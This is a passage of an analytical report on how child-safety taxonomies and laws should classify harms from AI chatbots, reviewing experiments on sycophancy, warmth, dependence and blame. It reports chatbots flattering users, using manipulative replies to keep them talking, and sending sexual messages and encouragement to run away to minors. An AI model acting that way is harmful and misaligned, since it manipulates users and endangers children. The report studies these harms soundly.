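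By the end of the experiment, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, and it might be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose topics on which agreement could be harmful. The experiment also doesn't measure how sycophantic today's chatbots are, since the researchers instructed an older model, GPT-4o, to behave that way.

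In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. This may not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who used a different comparison. In their reading experiment, the alternative to flattery was a reply that sided with the people who thought the user was wrong. Some of the effect they found may therefore come from the absence of criticism rather than from praise.

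A model can be a participant even if users do much of the shaping themselves. Users may well do so: when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. But a human groomer's victim also steers the conversation, and the groomer is still taking part. The model is a participant if it contributes something of its own. The experiments are good evidence that it does, because the researchers assigned its manner at random, and people who were otherwise alike ended up with different attitudes.

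Memory seems to matter less than one might expect. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats. These participants noticed the memory, but it made little difference to how attached they became. People also found the warm models more personalised than the cold ones, even when neither had memory. In Ibrahim's trial, too, users felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over three weeks, although the software wiped the history after every session. A stored history is one of the features that make a companion look like a contact risk, but in these trials the model's manner within each conversation mattered more.

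### Whether people respond to it socially

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University began testing whether people apply social rules to computers. In their best-known design, participants completed a tutoring session on a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they answered the questions on that same computer than when they used a second one, much as people might soften a criticism to someone's face. The participants were experienced computer users, and afterwards they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. The resulting theory is called "computers are social actors". Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, summarize it as the idea that people tend to treat computers and other technologies like social actors.

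The effect may depend on novelty. When the psychologist Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original experiment in 2023, participants no longer treated a desktop computer this way. But chatbots are newer than desktop computers and far more sociable, so the effect may still apply to them.

Research on human-machine communication starts from a gap in older communication theory, which treated machines as channels between people, like the telephone. Andrea Guzman and Seth Lewis argued in 2020 that this view leaves no place for a machine that people talk to. They proposed studying separately what such a machine does as a communicator, how people relate to it, and how it affects ideas about the difference between humans and machines. EU Kids Online cites them in the background chapter of its report on children and generative AI. The network argues that generative AI is "no longer a medium", in the sense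 of a channel between two or more humans, because developers design it to enter a communicative relationship with its users.

This description persuasively distinguishes a chatbot from a chat room, but it doesn't show that people respond to the chatbot socially. People rarely grow fond of automated telephone menus, even though those also take one side of an exchange.

Nomisha Kurian's work addresses children more directly. Kurian compared research on child development with real cases in which children, or adults posing as children, had talked to AI systems. She describes an "empathy gap" between how fluently chatbots talk and how poorly they may handle the emotional and unpredictable parts of a conversation, a mismatch that children are likely to miss. According to the University of Cambridge, children are much more likely than adults to treat chatbots as human, and research has found that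 they disclose more about their mental health to a friendly-looking robot than to an adult.

However, not all the cases support the participant view. In 2021 Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, told a 10-year-old to touch a live electrical plug with a coin. That instruction would be just as dangerous in a book of party games, so a content label fits it well. By contrast, Snapchat's My AI gave a user it had reason to think was a 13-year-old girl tips on losing her virginity to a 31-year-old. Here the harm depends on what the user had said about herself. Kurian's study analyses cases rather than running an experiment, so it can explain why children might trust a chatbot too much but cannot measure how often they do.

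In an experiment for *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two short transcripts in which a student complains to an AI that classmates ignored their ideas. In one, the AI says that it cares and is always there to listen. In the other, it says that AI has no feelings and offers similar advice in a more impersonal tone. Of the children who expressed a preference, 67% chose the warm version, 14% chose the impersonal one, and the rest liked both equally. The children also felt emotionally closer to the warm AI, rating their closeness to it 3.62 out of 5, against 2.83 for the impersonal one. Parents were twice as likely as their children to prefer the impersonal version.

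Children who preferred the warm version had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the impersonal one. Perhaps these children have more need of a sympathetic listener, but the survey can't establish this. It also can't separate the effect of the impersonal tone from that of the reminder that AI has no feelings, because the two always appeared together. More importantly, the children only read the transcripts, so they were warming to text about somebody else, as people do to characters in a novel. Kim and colleagues therefore show that friendly wording appeals to children, but leave open how much a real conversation would add.

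### Whether social response needs belief

Children often say they know a chatbot is not a person, as Marika did when she told EU Kids Online that she confided in "something that's not alive". Such remarks are not a serious problem for the participant view, because people also respond socially to things they don't believe are people.

Adults' behaviour suggests that people can treat a model as a participant without believing it is conscious. At the end of Kirk's trial, participants could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Most did not believe that AI is truly conscious, and on average they saw the model as more of a tool than a friend. Yet 44% said goodbye, and those who did reported much more sadness about the conversations ending. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 chats in which participants had kept writing after a manipulative reply. Participants were polite in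 43% of these chats, and one of the polite ones reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough".

Politeness is an easy habit, and people who thank a chatbot may be no more vulnerable to it than people who don't. How strongly people respond may also depend on what they believe about the chatbot. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, participants who saw the companion chatbot as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. But the researchers did not control who saw it that way, and a person who expects a chatbot to be important might easily report both.

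To test whether sounding human matters, Cheng and colleagues made some replies sound human and others sound like a machine. The sycophantic replies had much the same effect on people's judgement either way. This counts against the participant view, at least for flattery. Being told "you were right" may persuade people even when the reply sounds like a machine.

So people can respond socially to a chatbot without believing it is a person, but that response doesn't cause every chatbot harm. A taxonomy shouldn't record a counterpart just because the user was polite to the chatbot, since politeness doesn't show that the social response contributed to the harm.

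### Whether a counterpart needs intentions or a mind

Grooming has a purpose, and people disagree about whether a language model can have purposes. An objector might therefore say that a chatbot cannot groom anyone, even if its messages closely resemble a human groomer's.

But behaviour can work towards a result that nobody intended. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between replies, collected in single interactions, which strengthens whatever people prefer. Participants in Cheng's experiments rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. In Kirk's trial, people found the warm models more engaging by 11 points in the first conversation, but by only 4 points in the twentieth. Training on first impressions would therefore favour flattery and warmth even if no developer had asked for either, and the chatbot would behave as if it were trying to win the user over.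 A taxonomy only needs to record that this happens regularly enough to predict, without deciding whether anyone intended it, as a court may have to do before punishing someone.

Leaving intentions out would cause many false alarms, though, if a helpline classed chatbots with groomers and kept the same warning signs. Child-protection workers treat an adult's early kindness to a child as a warning sign because groomers use it to prepare for later abuse. A chatbot's early kindness need not be preparation for anything. Nearly every companion chatbot is friendly at first, and presumably most of those conversations stay harmless. The participant view is safer if the taxonomy records that the other party was a model without implying that the model had a plan.

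Treating the model as a participant does not require assuming that it is conscious. Databases of chess games list programs such as Stockfish as players without implying that they are conscious, because one side's moves make no sense without the other's. A record of a conversation can name a model as a participant for the same reason. The EU Kids Online report that calls generative AI a communicative partner also says that such systems are far from understanding what they are doing.

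Users' beliefs about AI consciousness are a separate matter, and conversation can change them. Kirk's participants who talked with a warm model for a month scored about 5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, for belief that AI is conscious than those who talked with a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect. This finding is about people and would hold even if the model experienced nothing.

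### Trials of loneliness and dependence

If a chatbot acts on people as a social partner, we might expect weeks of talking to one to change their social lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports a trial that measured this. In that trial and three others, people's social lives changed much less than enthusiasts or critics might have predicted.

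| Trial | Participants | Comparison | What differed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Text or two kinds of voice; open, personal or impersonal topics | Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent | Little or nothing between the assigned groups |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, three weeks | Replika or word games | Nothing overall | Loneliness, social health and relationships |
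| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, four weeks | Warmer or colder models | Attachment and wish for future AI companionship | Emotional and social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 adults, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Satisfaction with social interactions; willingness to ask AI for advice | Time with others; feeling understood by people |

Accounts of Fang's trial disagree about whether the assigned conditions had an effect. The March 2025 version reports that people using voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text, by at most about a tenth of a point on four- or five-point scales. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites the trial as finding no significant effect. Differences this small would matter little to any one person even if they were real.

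The association with heavier use is clearer, but participants chose how long to chat. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad month could have led someone both to use the chatbot more and to end up lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. The same problem applies if users themselves chose whether to keep talking to a companion.

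Guingrich and Graziano's trial is the clearest null result, because it compared Replika, a real companion app, with word games that involved no chatbot. Each group spent at least ten minutes a day on its task. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks after the trial, the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika. With 183 people, the trial could have missed a small effect, but not a dramatic one.

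Chatbots may also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness because users felt heard. In Kirk's trial, warm models slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month and the models did not improve emotional health.

These averages could hide people who fared badly. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the model while liking it less, a pattern they compare to dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one. Because the measure is based on ratings of the model and sadness at parting, it is a possible early sign of trouble, not a diagnosis.

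The null results are good evidence that talking to a chatbot for a few minutes a day is not harmful in itself, but they are weaker evidence against the participant view. Most of children's conversations with people online do no harm either, and taxonomies still have a contact category for the ones that do. Participants in Fang's trial averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. These trials did not test anything close to spending whole evenings with a companion.

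### From adults to children

The average participant was 40 in Fang's trial, 34 in Guingrich and Graziano's, and 42 in the experiment on goodbyes. None of the month-long trials included children. Kim's experiment did, but it involved no chatting.

Children, like adults, can probably respond socially to something they know is a machine. If adults reassure a chatbot before leaving it for good, it would be strange if 11-year-olds never did. Kim and colleagues also found that younger children trusted the warm chatbot slightly more than older children did, although the link with age was weak.

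The effects could be larger or smaller in teenagers than in Ibrahim's participants, most of whom had years of friendships to compare the chatbot with. A teenager who is still learning how friendships work might come to expect too much understanding from other people, or might hardly be affected because they spend several hours a day with other people at school. Children may also get used to chatbots faster than adults. Tine and the other Norwegian girls who flirted with one to see how far it would go were not obviously captivated by it.

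The trials also provide no evidence about sexual messages to a child, because no ethics committee would approve an experiment that sent them. Evidence on the worst outcomes has to come from cases such as R's, where it is much harder to establish what the chatbot caused.

### Sorting harms by how they come about

Even if the evidence about messages, models and users is good enough, a taxonomy could sort harms by their effects, or by who ought to prevent them, without treating the model as a participant.

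The best reason to sort harms by mechanism is that it helps prevent them. Doctors distinguish infections spread by water from those spread by insects, even when both cause a fever, because boiling water prevents only the first kind. De Freitas and colleagues similarly distinguish "content-based risks", such as a chatbot giving a bad answer to someone in a mental health crisis, from the "relational risk" of emotional manipulation. A company can deal with the bad answer by changing what it says. Rewording "I want to say one more thing" would not solve the problem, because the chatbot would still be saying something of the kind to someone who is trying to leave.

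Researchers often know less about mechanisms than this suggests. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the sentence about one more thing kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while more demanding replies made people angry, which led them to write back. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people continued. But the researchers randomized only the messages and asked people about their feelings afterwards. People who had stayed to hear the one more thing might well have reported curiosity to explain to themselves why they had stayed. If a carefully designed experiment leaves this much doubt, a helpline worker on a ten-minute call has little chance of identifying the mechanism.

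The worker can usually find out what was on the other side of the conversation, though, and sometimes who began the harmful part. Zhang and colleagues' four roles already record who began it. The worker can write down both facts without a theory of why the exchange did harm, and researchers can use them to test such theories later. As with suicide content in Insafe's early totals, nobody can find out whether conversations with models do a different kind of damage from web pages if the records put both under "harmful content". Recording the model as a participant leaves open whom to blame, although critics worry that in practice it would let companies avoid blame.

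This argument is more modest than the four premises implied, because it only requires a taxonomy to record what researchers would need to identify a mechanism, not to sort harms by mechanisms that nobody has yet established. It is also stronger for some harms than for others. The months of messages in the BBC's case depended on what the boy wrote back, so a record of them that left out the model would make little sense. A single flattering answer swayed people who merely read it, so it can be classified as content without losing much.

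## The cases for content, for product and for more than one label

If a taxonomy can file one flattering answer under content without losing much, perhaps it could do the same with everything a chatbot writes. This is the content view, and it has four premises:

1. A chatbot's user receives text, images or speech that a service supplies.
2. Whether this material is dangerous often does not depend on who or what produced it.
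3. People can define kinds of dangerous material, audit a service for them and filter them out.
4. A taxonomy should use categories that somebody can act on.

### Content: self-harm instructions and slow isolation

Instructions for self-harm suit this argument well. They are as dangerous in a chatbot's reply as in a forum post, and a reader in crisis can act on them without feeling attached to the source. A tester can ask the chatbot for them, reviewers should rarely disagree about whether a reply contains them, and the company can block the reply before anyone reads it. Slides on chatbots and violence from Better Internet for Kids (2026) argue that Anthropic's Claude proves guardrails are technically possible and most companies choose not to use them.

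The length of a conversation can still affect whether the chatbot gives the instructions. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, forthcoming 2027) quotes OpenAI's admission that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It adds that people may trust bad advice more when it comes from a companion. A supporter of the content view can accept both points, because blocking the instructions removes the danger however the conversation led to them.

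Slow isolation from friends is much harder to treat as content, because a reviewer could read every reply from the chatbot and find nothing to remove. Suppose a teenager talks to a chatbot every evening for four months and gradually stops answering her friends' messages. The chatbot has never criticised the friends. Its replies have been kind and attentive, and it has been available at two in the morning.

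One answer is that the usual content categories are too coarse. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companionship behaviour, has one label for replies that present the chatbot as better than human company and another for replies that encourage the user to stay engaged beyond what they asked for. Such labels would catch the chatbot that told Lena, the invented 14-year-old, that it understood her better than her friends did, but would miss one that was merely kind and always available.

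Another answer is to treat the whole transcript as one piece of content. A reviewer might then notice that the teenager mentions her friends less each week. But this reviewer is reading what both sides wrote, and in what order, which is what supporters of the participant view want a taxonomy to record. If content can mean an entire exchange, there is little difference between the two views except their names.

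*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) reports consultations with child development experts and AI companies. It focuses on how models behave and how interactions develop, because a general chatbot "can become a companion in private". At a session of the Paris Peace Forum, governments, companies and charities discussed whether this approach would work better across countries than relying mainly on content categories. Sonia Livingstone, co-author of the 4Cs, contributed to the report but does not necessarily endorse all of it. The consultations show what specialists worry about but did not test whether a behavioural scheme prevents more harm than a content scheme.

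### Product: who controls the chatbot

The product view places responsibility on the company, which chooses the chatbot's persona, what it remembers, when it is available and what its training rewards. These choices produce the patterns that hurt people, and only the company can change them or pay for the damage. On this view, labeling the model a participant shifts blame to something that cannot be held responsible.

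*Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026) makes this case for Public Citizen, an American consumer group. Claypool calls AI companions "unsafe and defective" products, and argues that companies have an incentive to maximise the number of users, the time they spend and the personal information they give away. He also cites a Harvard case study of Replika, whose own research found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma or divorce. Executives considered turning Replika into a mental health app but decided against it. Its founder asked, "What if they come to our app and something bad happens". This suggests the company knew that vulnerable people relied on its product, which matters more for judging the company than anything in a single chat.

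Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, gives a philosophical argument that does not depend on bad motives. A companion's provider can decide how it responds, rewrite its personality and replace it while the relationship carries on. No outsider has that power over an ordinary friendship. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed sexually explicit role-play, and users found companions they had known for months or years "cold" or "a different person". They could complain to the chatbot, although it had not made the change.

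Lange argues that it is wrong, unless something weightier justifies it, to design a product that invites the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping this power over it. He answers three objections:

- **Other relationships also have someone in charge.** Parents can set a nanny's hours and duties, but they can't rewrite her temperament. If they dislike it, they have to hire somebody else.
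- **The terms of service explain what the product is.** A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust cannot cancel the resulting obligations with a disclaimer.
- **Users know that they are talking to an AI.** The expectations come from memory, warmth and personal attention, and a user can form them while knowing exactly what the software is.

The reply about users' knowledge depends partly on factual claims that Lange does not test. On average, Kirk's participants saw the model as more of a tool than a friend, so they may not have expected much commitment from it. A user can be sad to say goodbye to a model without believing that it owed them loyalty.

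Lange's argument also supports only part of the product view. He compares the provider to Cyrano de Bergerac, who hides beneath a balcony and supplies the words Christian uses to woo Roxane. Roxane is addressing Christian, even if she later learns that Cyrano wrote the words. Similarly, a user confides in the persona, not in the company behind it. Lange therefore holds that the company controls the conversation and owes the user something, but is not the user's counterpart. A taxonomy that recorded only the company would leave out whom the child thought she was talking to.

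Supporters of the product view must also account for replies that nobody at the company chose. Lange answers that a company can control the range of a chatbot's behaviour without choosing each reply. Teo and colleagues find it harder to attribute a chatbot's simulated empathy to the developer alone, because users' ratings help to shape it. But the company still decided to train on those ratings and to release the result. The argument for the product view is weaker when someone downloads an openly available model and runs a companion at home, because no company can rewrite or withdraw that companion overnight.

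A different objection is that "harmful design" is too vague to use. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from an American technology think tank, criticises proposed chatbot rules for "nebulous definitions" of harm and for borrowing the idea of online addiction from debates about social media. The criticism has some force, because a design that makes people too dependent is harder to define than self-harm instructions. Memory and constant availability may keep a lonely teenager from seeing friends, but they also make a companion chatbot useful to someone who is housebound.

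### Does naming the model move the blame?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to an AI "agent". *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) focuses more on the risk to users, and uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe how responsibility can fall on the nearest human when people treat a system as autonomous.

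*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how people assign blame for harm involving AI. The researchers asked 199 American adults to act as jurors in two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company running the AI, its user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

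About 36% of participants blamed the AI at least once. One of them gave the victim 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. This participant then cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%, which left none for the AI. The company would have had 55% if it had taken over the AI's share.

In 73% of the judgements that blamed the AI, the company did not take on the AI's full share of the blame. Much of this could be simple arithmetic, because removing the AI and scaling up the other parties' shares in proportion raises all of them. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only shifts beyond this proportional increase, blame moved to the victim or user in 27% of judgements. In a real case, this could reduce the victim's compensation.

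The experiment only partly supports the worry. None of the cases involved a companion chatbot, and every participant had the AI on the list from the start. Without a comparison group that never had this option, the researchers could not show that listing the AI made people blame the company less. They also found only a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing everyday AI systems as humanlike, so some people may blame a machine simply because it did the damage.

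In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts. They rated how far the AI, its user and its developer had each caused the outcome, and could raise one rating without lowering another. In one version, the user had asked only for money, the AI had chosen the crime, and the developer had skipped security tests. Participants rated the developer as about as much of a cause as the AI. Ratings of the user were lower than in an earlier experiment that did not mention a developer, while ratings of the AI were nearly the same.

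People can therefore hold an AI and its maker responsible at the same time, at least when the question allows it. This is a good reason for a taxonomy to record the model and the company separately, so that naming one doesn't reduce the responsibility assigned to the other.

### Can the contract category hold the harm?

The contract category of the 4Cs already covers the company's role, even when a child has accepted its terms unknowingly or a parent or school has accepted them instead. Livingstone and Stoilova mainly had marketing, data use and insecure services in mind. But they also describe arrangements that pose safety risks over which children have "little control or means of escape", a description that fits an AI companion that a company can alter at will.

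| What happens | Does contract cover it? |
|---|---|
| The company raises its price once a user depends on the companion | Yes, as commercial exploitation |
| The company reuses what a child has confided | Yes, as data processing |
| The company designs the app to prolong conversations | Yes, as persuasive design, which the grid already lists |
| An update changes a companion that a child is attached to | Probably, though none of the examples is similar |
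| The company ignores complaints about a harmful character | Doubtful: the wording on "ill-designed" services mentions only identity theft, fraud and scams |
| The chatbot starts a sexual role-play | Only by stretching: the sexual examples are crimes such as trafficking and the streaming of child sexual abuse |

Contract can record much of what the company did, but it is a poor label for what happened to the child. Someone who read only "contract risk" in R's record might picture an unfair subscription. Widening the category to cover every harm from a badly designed service would also bring in cases of grooming by humans, who use such services too, and nobody would move those cases out of contact. A case involving an AI companion differs because there is no other person to record, and the label "contract" would leave that unclear.

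*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which law students at Sciences Po produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes the consumer approach. It identifies memory, emotional mirroring, humanlike design and constant availability as the features that create lasting, relationship-like engagement, and it finds gaps in how EU law deals with the risks. One advantage of this approach is that an investigator can check whether an app has these features without reading anybody's private chats.

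### Intimacy capitalism

Teo and colleagues think existing categories will not be enough, and call for a dedicated theory of harm from companion AI to explain what is harmful, for whom and in which contexts. Laws usually protect people whose vulnerability is known in advance, such as children, but a companion's user may become vulnerable only through months of conversation. Dependence builds up slowly, with no obvious moment of injury. It is also hard to prove that a company intended a particular reply, because the model's output is partly unpredictable.

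They propose the term "intimacy capitalism" for a business model in which companies profit from close relationships that they can change or end. A company might, for example, raise its subscription price once a user has become emotionally dependent. They distinguish this from surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's term for profiting from data about people's behaviour. Companion companies typically charge subscriptions instead of selling advertising, and the conversations happen in private, where researchers and regulators can see very little.

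Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues had already used the phrase in *Fasten your seatbelt* (2023), published in the Danish newspaper Politiken, to argue that technology companies now compete for people's intimacy as well as their attention. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) develops the related idea that companions promise intimacy but their structure rules out a reciprocal relationship that respects the user's autonomy.

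The contrast over subscriptions is not clear-cut. Claypool points out that Meta, Google, Snapchat and Character.AI all offer companions or similar chatbots for free. Subscribers who rarely open the app also pay as much as those who use it all evening, so companies may gain more from subscribers' attachment than from their time. Intimacy capitalism helps explain why a company might encourage dependence, but Teo and colleagues do not measure how often companies exploit that dependence. If a taxonomy recorded the price, the business model and any change to the companion, researchers could investigate this.

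### Objections to "friend" and "companion"

Some critics think the words commonly used about chatbots already treat them too much as participants. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, reject calling a chatbot a "friend", and object even to saying that someone "asked" it something or that it "told" them something. In their view, these words suggest an ability to communicate that the system lacks, and hide the people who build and use it. They compare a chatbot to a child's plush toy, which nobody would call a friend without adding "imaginary". They suggest describing what people use a system to do instead.

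The Japan Times' *AI is not your friend* (2025) likewise says that calling AI a friend, companion or agent is misleading marketing. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, from the American privacy group EPIC, objects to words that attribute intent or understanding to software. EPIC warns that people project responsibility onto machines even when they know they are dealing with machines.

However, users choose these words themselves. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 11.8% of chatbot users surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using one, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship in their own words. A helpline worker who avoided such language might miss what a caller meant.

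A helpline can record that a child called the chatbot a friend without using "friend" as a category. "Companion" is a more difficult category because it can mean either a type of product or a way of using one. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services found that separating "AI companions" from other chatbots is not meaningful for policy, although most of the documented emotional harms involved romance, intimacy or mental health support. A label based on how a product is marketed would miss a teenager who used ChatGPT as a boyfriend.

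### Recording more than one thing

The content, participant and product views describe different parts of the same incident. A sexual message is text, it may follow from months of conversation, and a company may have designed the service to encourage it. A record that allows only one label therefore leaves some of this out. Livingstone and Stoilova allow for hybrid risks in the 4Cs and expect them to become more common as the digital environment changes.

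Staff could tick several of the existing categories, or answer separate questions, each in its own field. The table shows how fields might work for the BBC's case of the 13-year-old boy.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was said | Declarations of love, criticism of his parents, sexual messages, encouragement to run away |
| How the exchange developed | A chatbot moved from sympathy to sexual messages over about eight months |
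| Who designed it | Character.AI; staff would need to check whether another user had written the persona |

The Integrity Institute's *Artificial Intimacy* already uses fields of this kind. Its entry on one-sided emotional connections, which covers both influencers and AI systems, lists the motive as financial, the legal status as "rarely criminalized", the victims as unaware and the practice as allowed by platforms' policies. Another field, for the matching abuse type in a list from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, is marked "none", so a moderator using only that list would have had no category for the case.

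Allowing several labels per case makes counting harder. If a helpline ticks content for 70 of its 100 cases, contact for 50 and contract for 30, it has 150 labels for 100 cases. A rise in contact cases the following year might mean that more children were in trouble, or only that staff had started ticking more boxes. Separate fields avoid some of this if staff choose one answer in each, because each field's totals then add up to 100. But a chat that was both sexual and threatening would lose one of those descriptions.

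Coders would also agree less often on whole records. If two coders agree on each field 85% of the time, and their disagreements on one field are unrelated to those on the others, they will agree on all three about 61% of the time. But a researcher who needs only one field can ignore disagreements about the others, which is an advantage over a single label meant to cover everything.

The most serious drawback of using several labels may be unclear responsibility. A content label suggests that a moderator should handle the case, a contact label suggests the police or a child-protection team, and a contract label suggests a consumer regulator. If a case has all three labels, each of these bodies could assume that another was dealing with it. A helpline could mark one label as the lead, but its staff would then have to decide whether the case was mainly content, contact or contract, which is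 the dispute that several labels were supposed to avoid.

Extra detail might even make people judge the humans involved more leniently. In the bank-hacking experiments, participants rated the user's causal role at 25 when the AI was described as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions, compared with 51 in an earlier experiment that treated the AI as one system. The rating fell only in the version where the AI had chosen the crime. The finding is about users, not companies, but it is a reason to be careful about a form that splits a chatbot into persona, memory and model without naming the company that assembled them.

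### The fifth C

A taxonomy could also give AI its own category. Practitioners discussed a fifth C for the 2021 revision, but it was for the consequences of risk or for crimes, not for technology. They left it to each country or organisation because countries outlaw different things and organisations have different purposes. A police hotline needs to know whether something is a crime, while a counsellor may care more about how the child is coping.

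These reasons apply poorly to chatbots. Whether a child was talking to a model does not depend on national law, and the same app may serve children in thirty countries. If each country classifies conversations with the app differently, nobody can compare the results, and comparison was the main reason for a shared scheme.

Guidance in England and the EU already classifies chatbots differently. England's safeguarding guidance for schools, which Eduverse's *KCSIE 2026* (2026) reproduces, now defines contact as harmful interaction with other users "or generative AI applications that simulate this". SWGfL, a British online safety charity, says the change covers chatbots and companion-style systems. The European Commission's guidelines put chatbots under advanced technology risks. The same conversation could therefore count as contact in an English school and as a technology risk in the EU.

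But a common approach doesn't require a fifth C. The existing categories describe a child's position, and a child can encounter AI in any of them. A false homework answer is content, and a classmate's deepfake is conduct. A category called "AI" would group both with R's chats, although the children would need very different help. Livingstone and Stoilova also kept their wording broad so that it would outlast the worries of the time, such as the deepfakes and viral challenges they mention. A shared field recording whether the other party was a person, a model or both would keep cases comparable without giving one technology its own category.

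### Facts and responsibility

Better evidence would settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could test whether a conversation harms people more than the same text on a page, and whether labels for single replies detect isolation before it becomes serious. They could also give one group of mock jurors a form that lists the AI and another group a form that lists only the company. If both groups blamed the company equally, critics would have less reason to fear that naming the model helps companies avoid blame. Evidence could also establish what a company knew about its users, but it is usually in documents that outsiders cannot see.

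Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose researchers proved that nobody at a company had intended its chatbot to become possessive, that training on users' ratings had caused the behaviour, and that the company could have found it by testing. People could still disagree about whether the company should have run the tests, how much it owes a child who enjoyed the attention, and whether a parent should have noticed. A harm taxonomy can record who chose the design and who began the harmful part of a conversation, but it can't settle what those people owed the child.

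The claim that the company is the "real counterpart" involves both kinds of disagreement. Lange and Claypool agree that companies control companion chatbots and should be accountable for them, but Lange denies that the user is in a relationship with the company. A helpline worker can record the name of the app without settling this dispute.

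## How laws have classified chatbots

A legislature that regulates chatbots has to define them, and the wording of the definition determines which companies have to comply. Some laws regulate what a chatbot can produce, others regulate its capacity for a relationship, and one regulates manipulation. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Law | What it regulates | What brings a chatbot in | What stays out |
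|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Online Safety Act | Content | Users can share its output or characters, it searches several websites, or it can generate pornography | A private chatbot that does none of these |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Platforms that carry other people's content | It is part of such a platform | Probably a standalone companion |
| EU: AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation and exploitation | It distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Manipulation that does less harm |
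| California: SB 243 | Products that can sustain a relationship | Humanlike, adaptive replies that can meet social needs | Customer service bots, most video game characters, standalone voice devices |
| New York: companion law | Products that simulate a relationship | Much the same | Tools designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help |
| Australia: code for designated internet services | Capacity to produce restricted content | A medium or high risk of sexual, self-harm or violent material | Dependence that involves no restricted content |

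### The United Kingdom: content and the missing mind

The Online Safety Act imposes duties on services where users can encounter each other's content, on search services and on services that publish pornography. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography.

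These conditions separate apps that a child might find very similar. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a service falls under the Act if users can publish their own characters for others to talk to, as they can on Character.AI. The characters' output counts as user-generated content because the definition includes material that a user produces with an automated tool. Replika gives each user a companion that no other user encounters, so it is not a user-to-user service. Asking whether other users might see the material makes sense for forum posts, which can harm everyone who reads them, but for companion chatbots it exempts the most private conversations, where parents and regulators are least likely to notice a problem.

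A social network's own chatbot may also fall outside the safety duties. Winston Taylor points out that a social platform has to act only on content from its users, which excludes anything its own accounts produce. Snapchat is a regulated service, but on this reading replies from its chatbot, My AI, might not trigger the duties unless the chatbot also counts as a search service.

Where the Act applies, it treats a chatbot's output as if a human had produced it. This works well for material harmful to children, because the legal question is how the material affects them, whoever or whatever wrote it.

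It works less well for illegal content. Many criminal offences require both conduct and a state of mind, such as intending to encourage a suicide. If nobody had that state of mind, the message may not count as illegal content, in which case the platform's duty to deal with such content does not apply. Under the Act, content from a bot can amount to an offence, but Winston Taylor reads that provision as covering only the conduct. The firm concludes that the Act does not expressly resolve whose state of mind counts.

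Section 192 does address this, at least for a platform deciding what to do about a message. Under *Part 11 Supplementary and general* of the Act, the platform asks whether it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the mental ones, and no reasonable grounds to infer a successful defence. For a bot's output, it applies both tests to "a person who may be assumed to control the bot or tool", or to the actual controller if it knows who that is.

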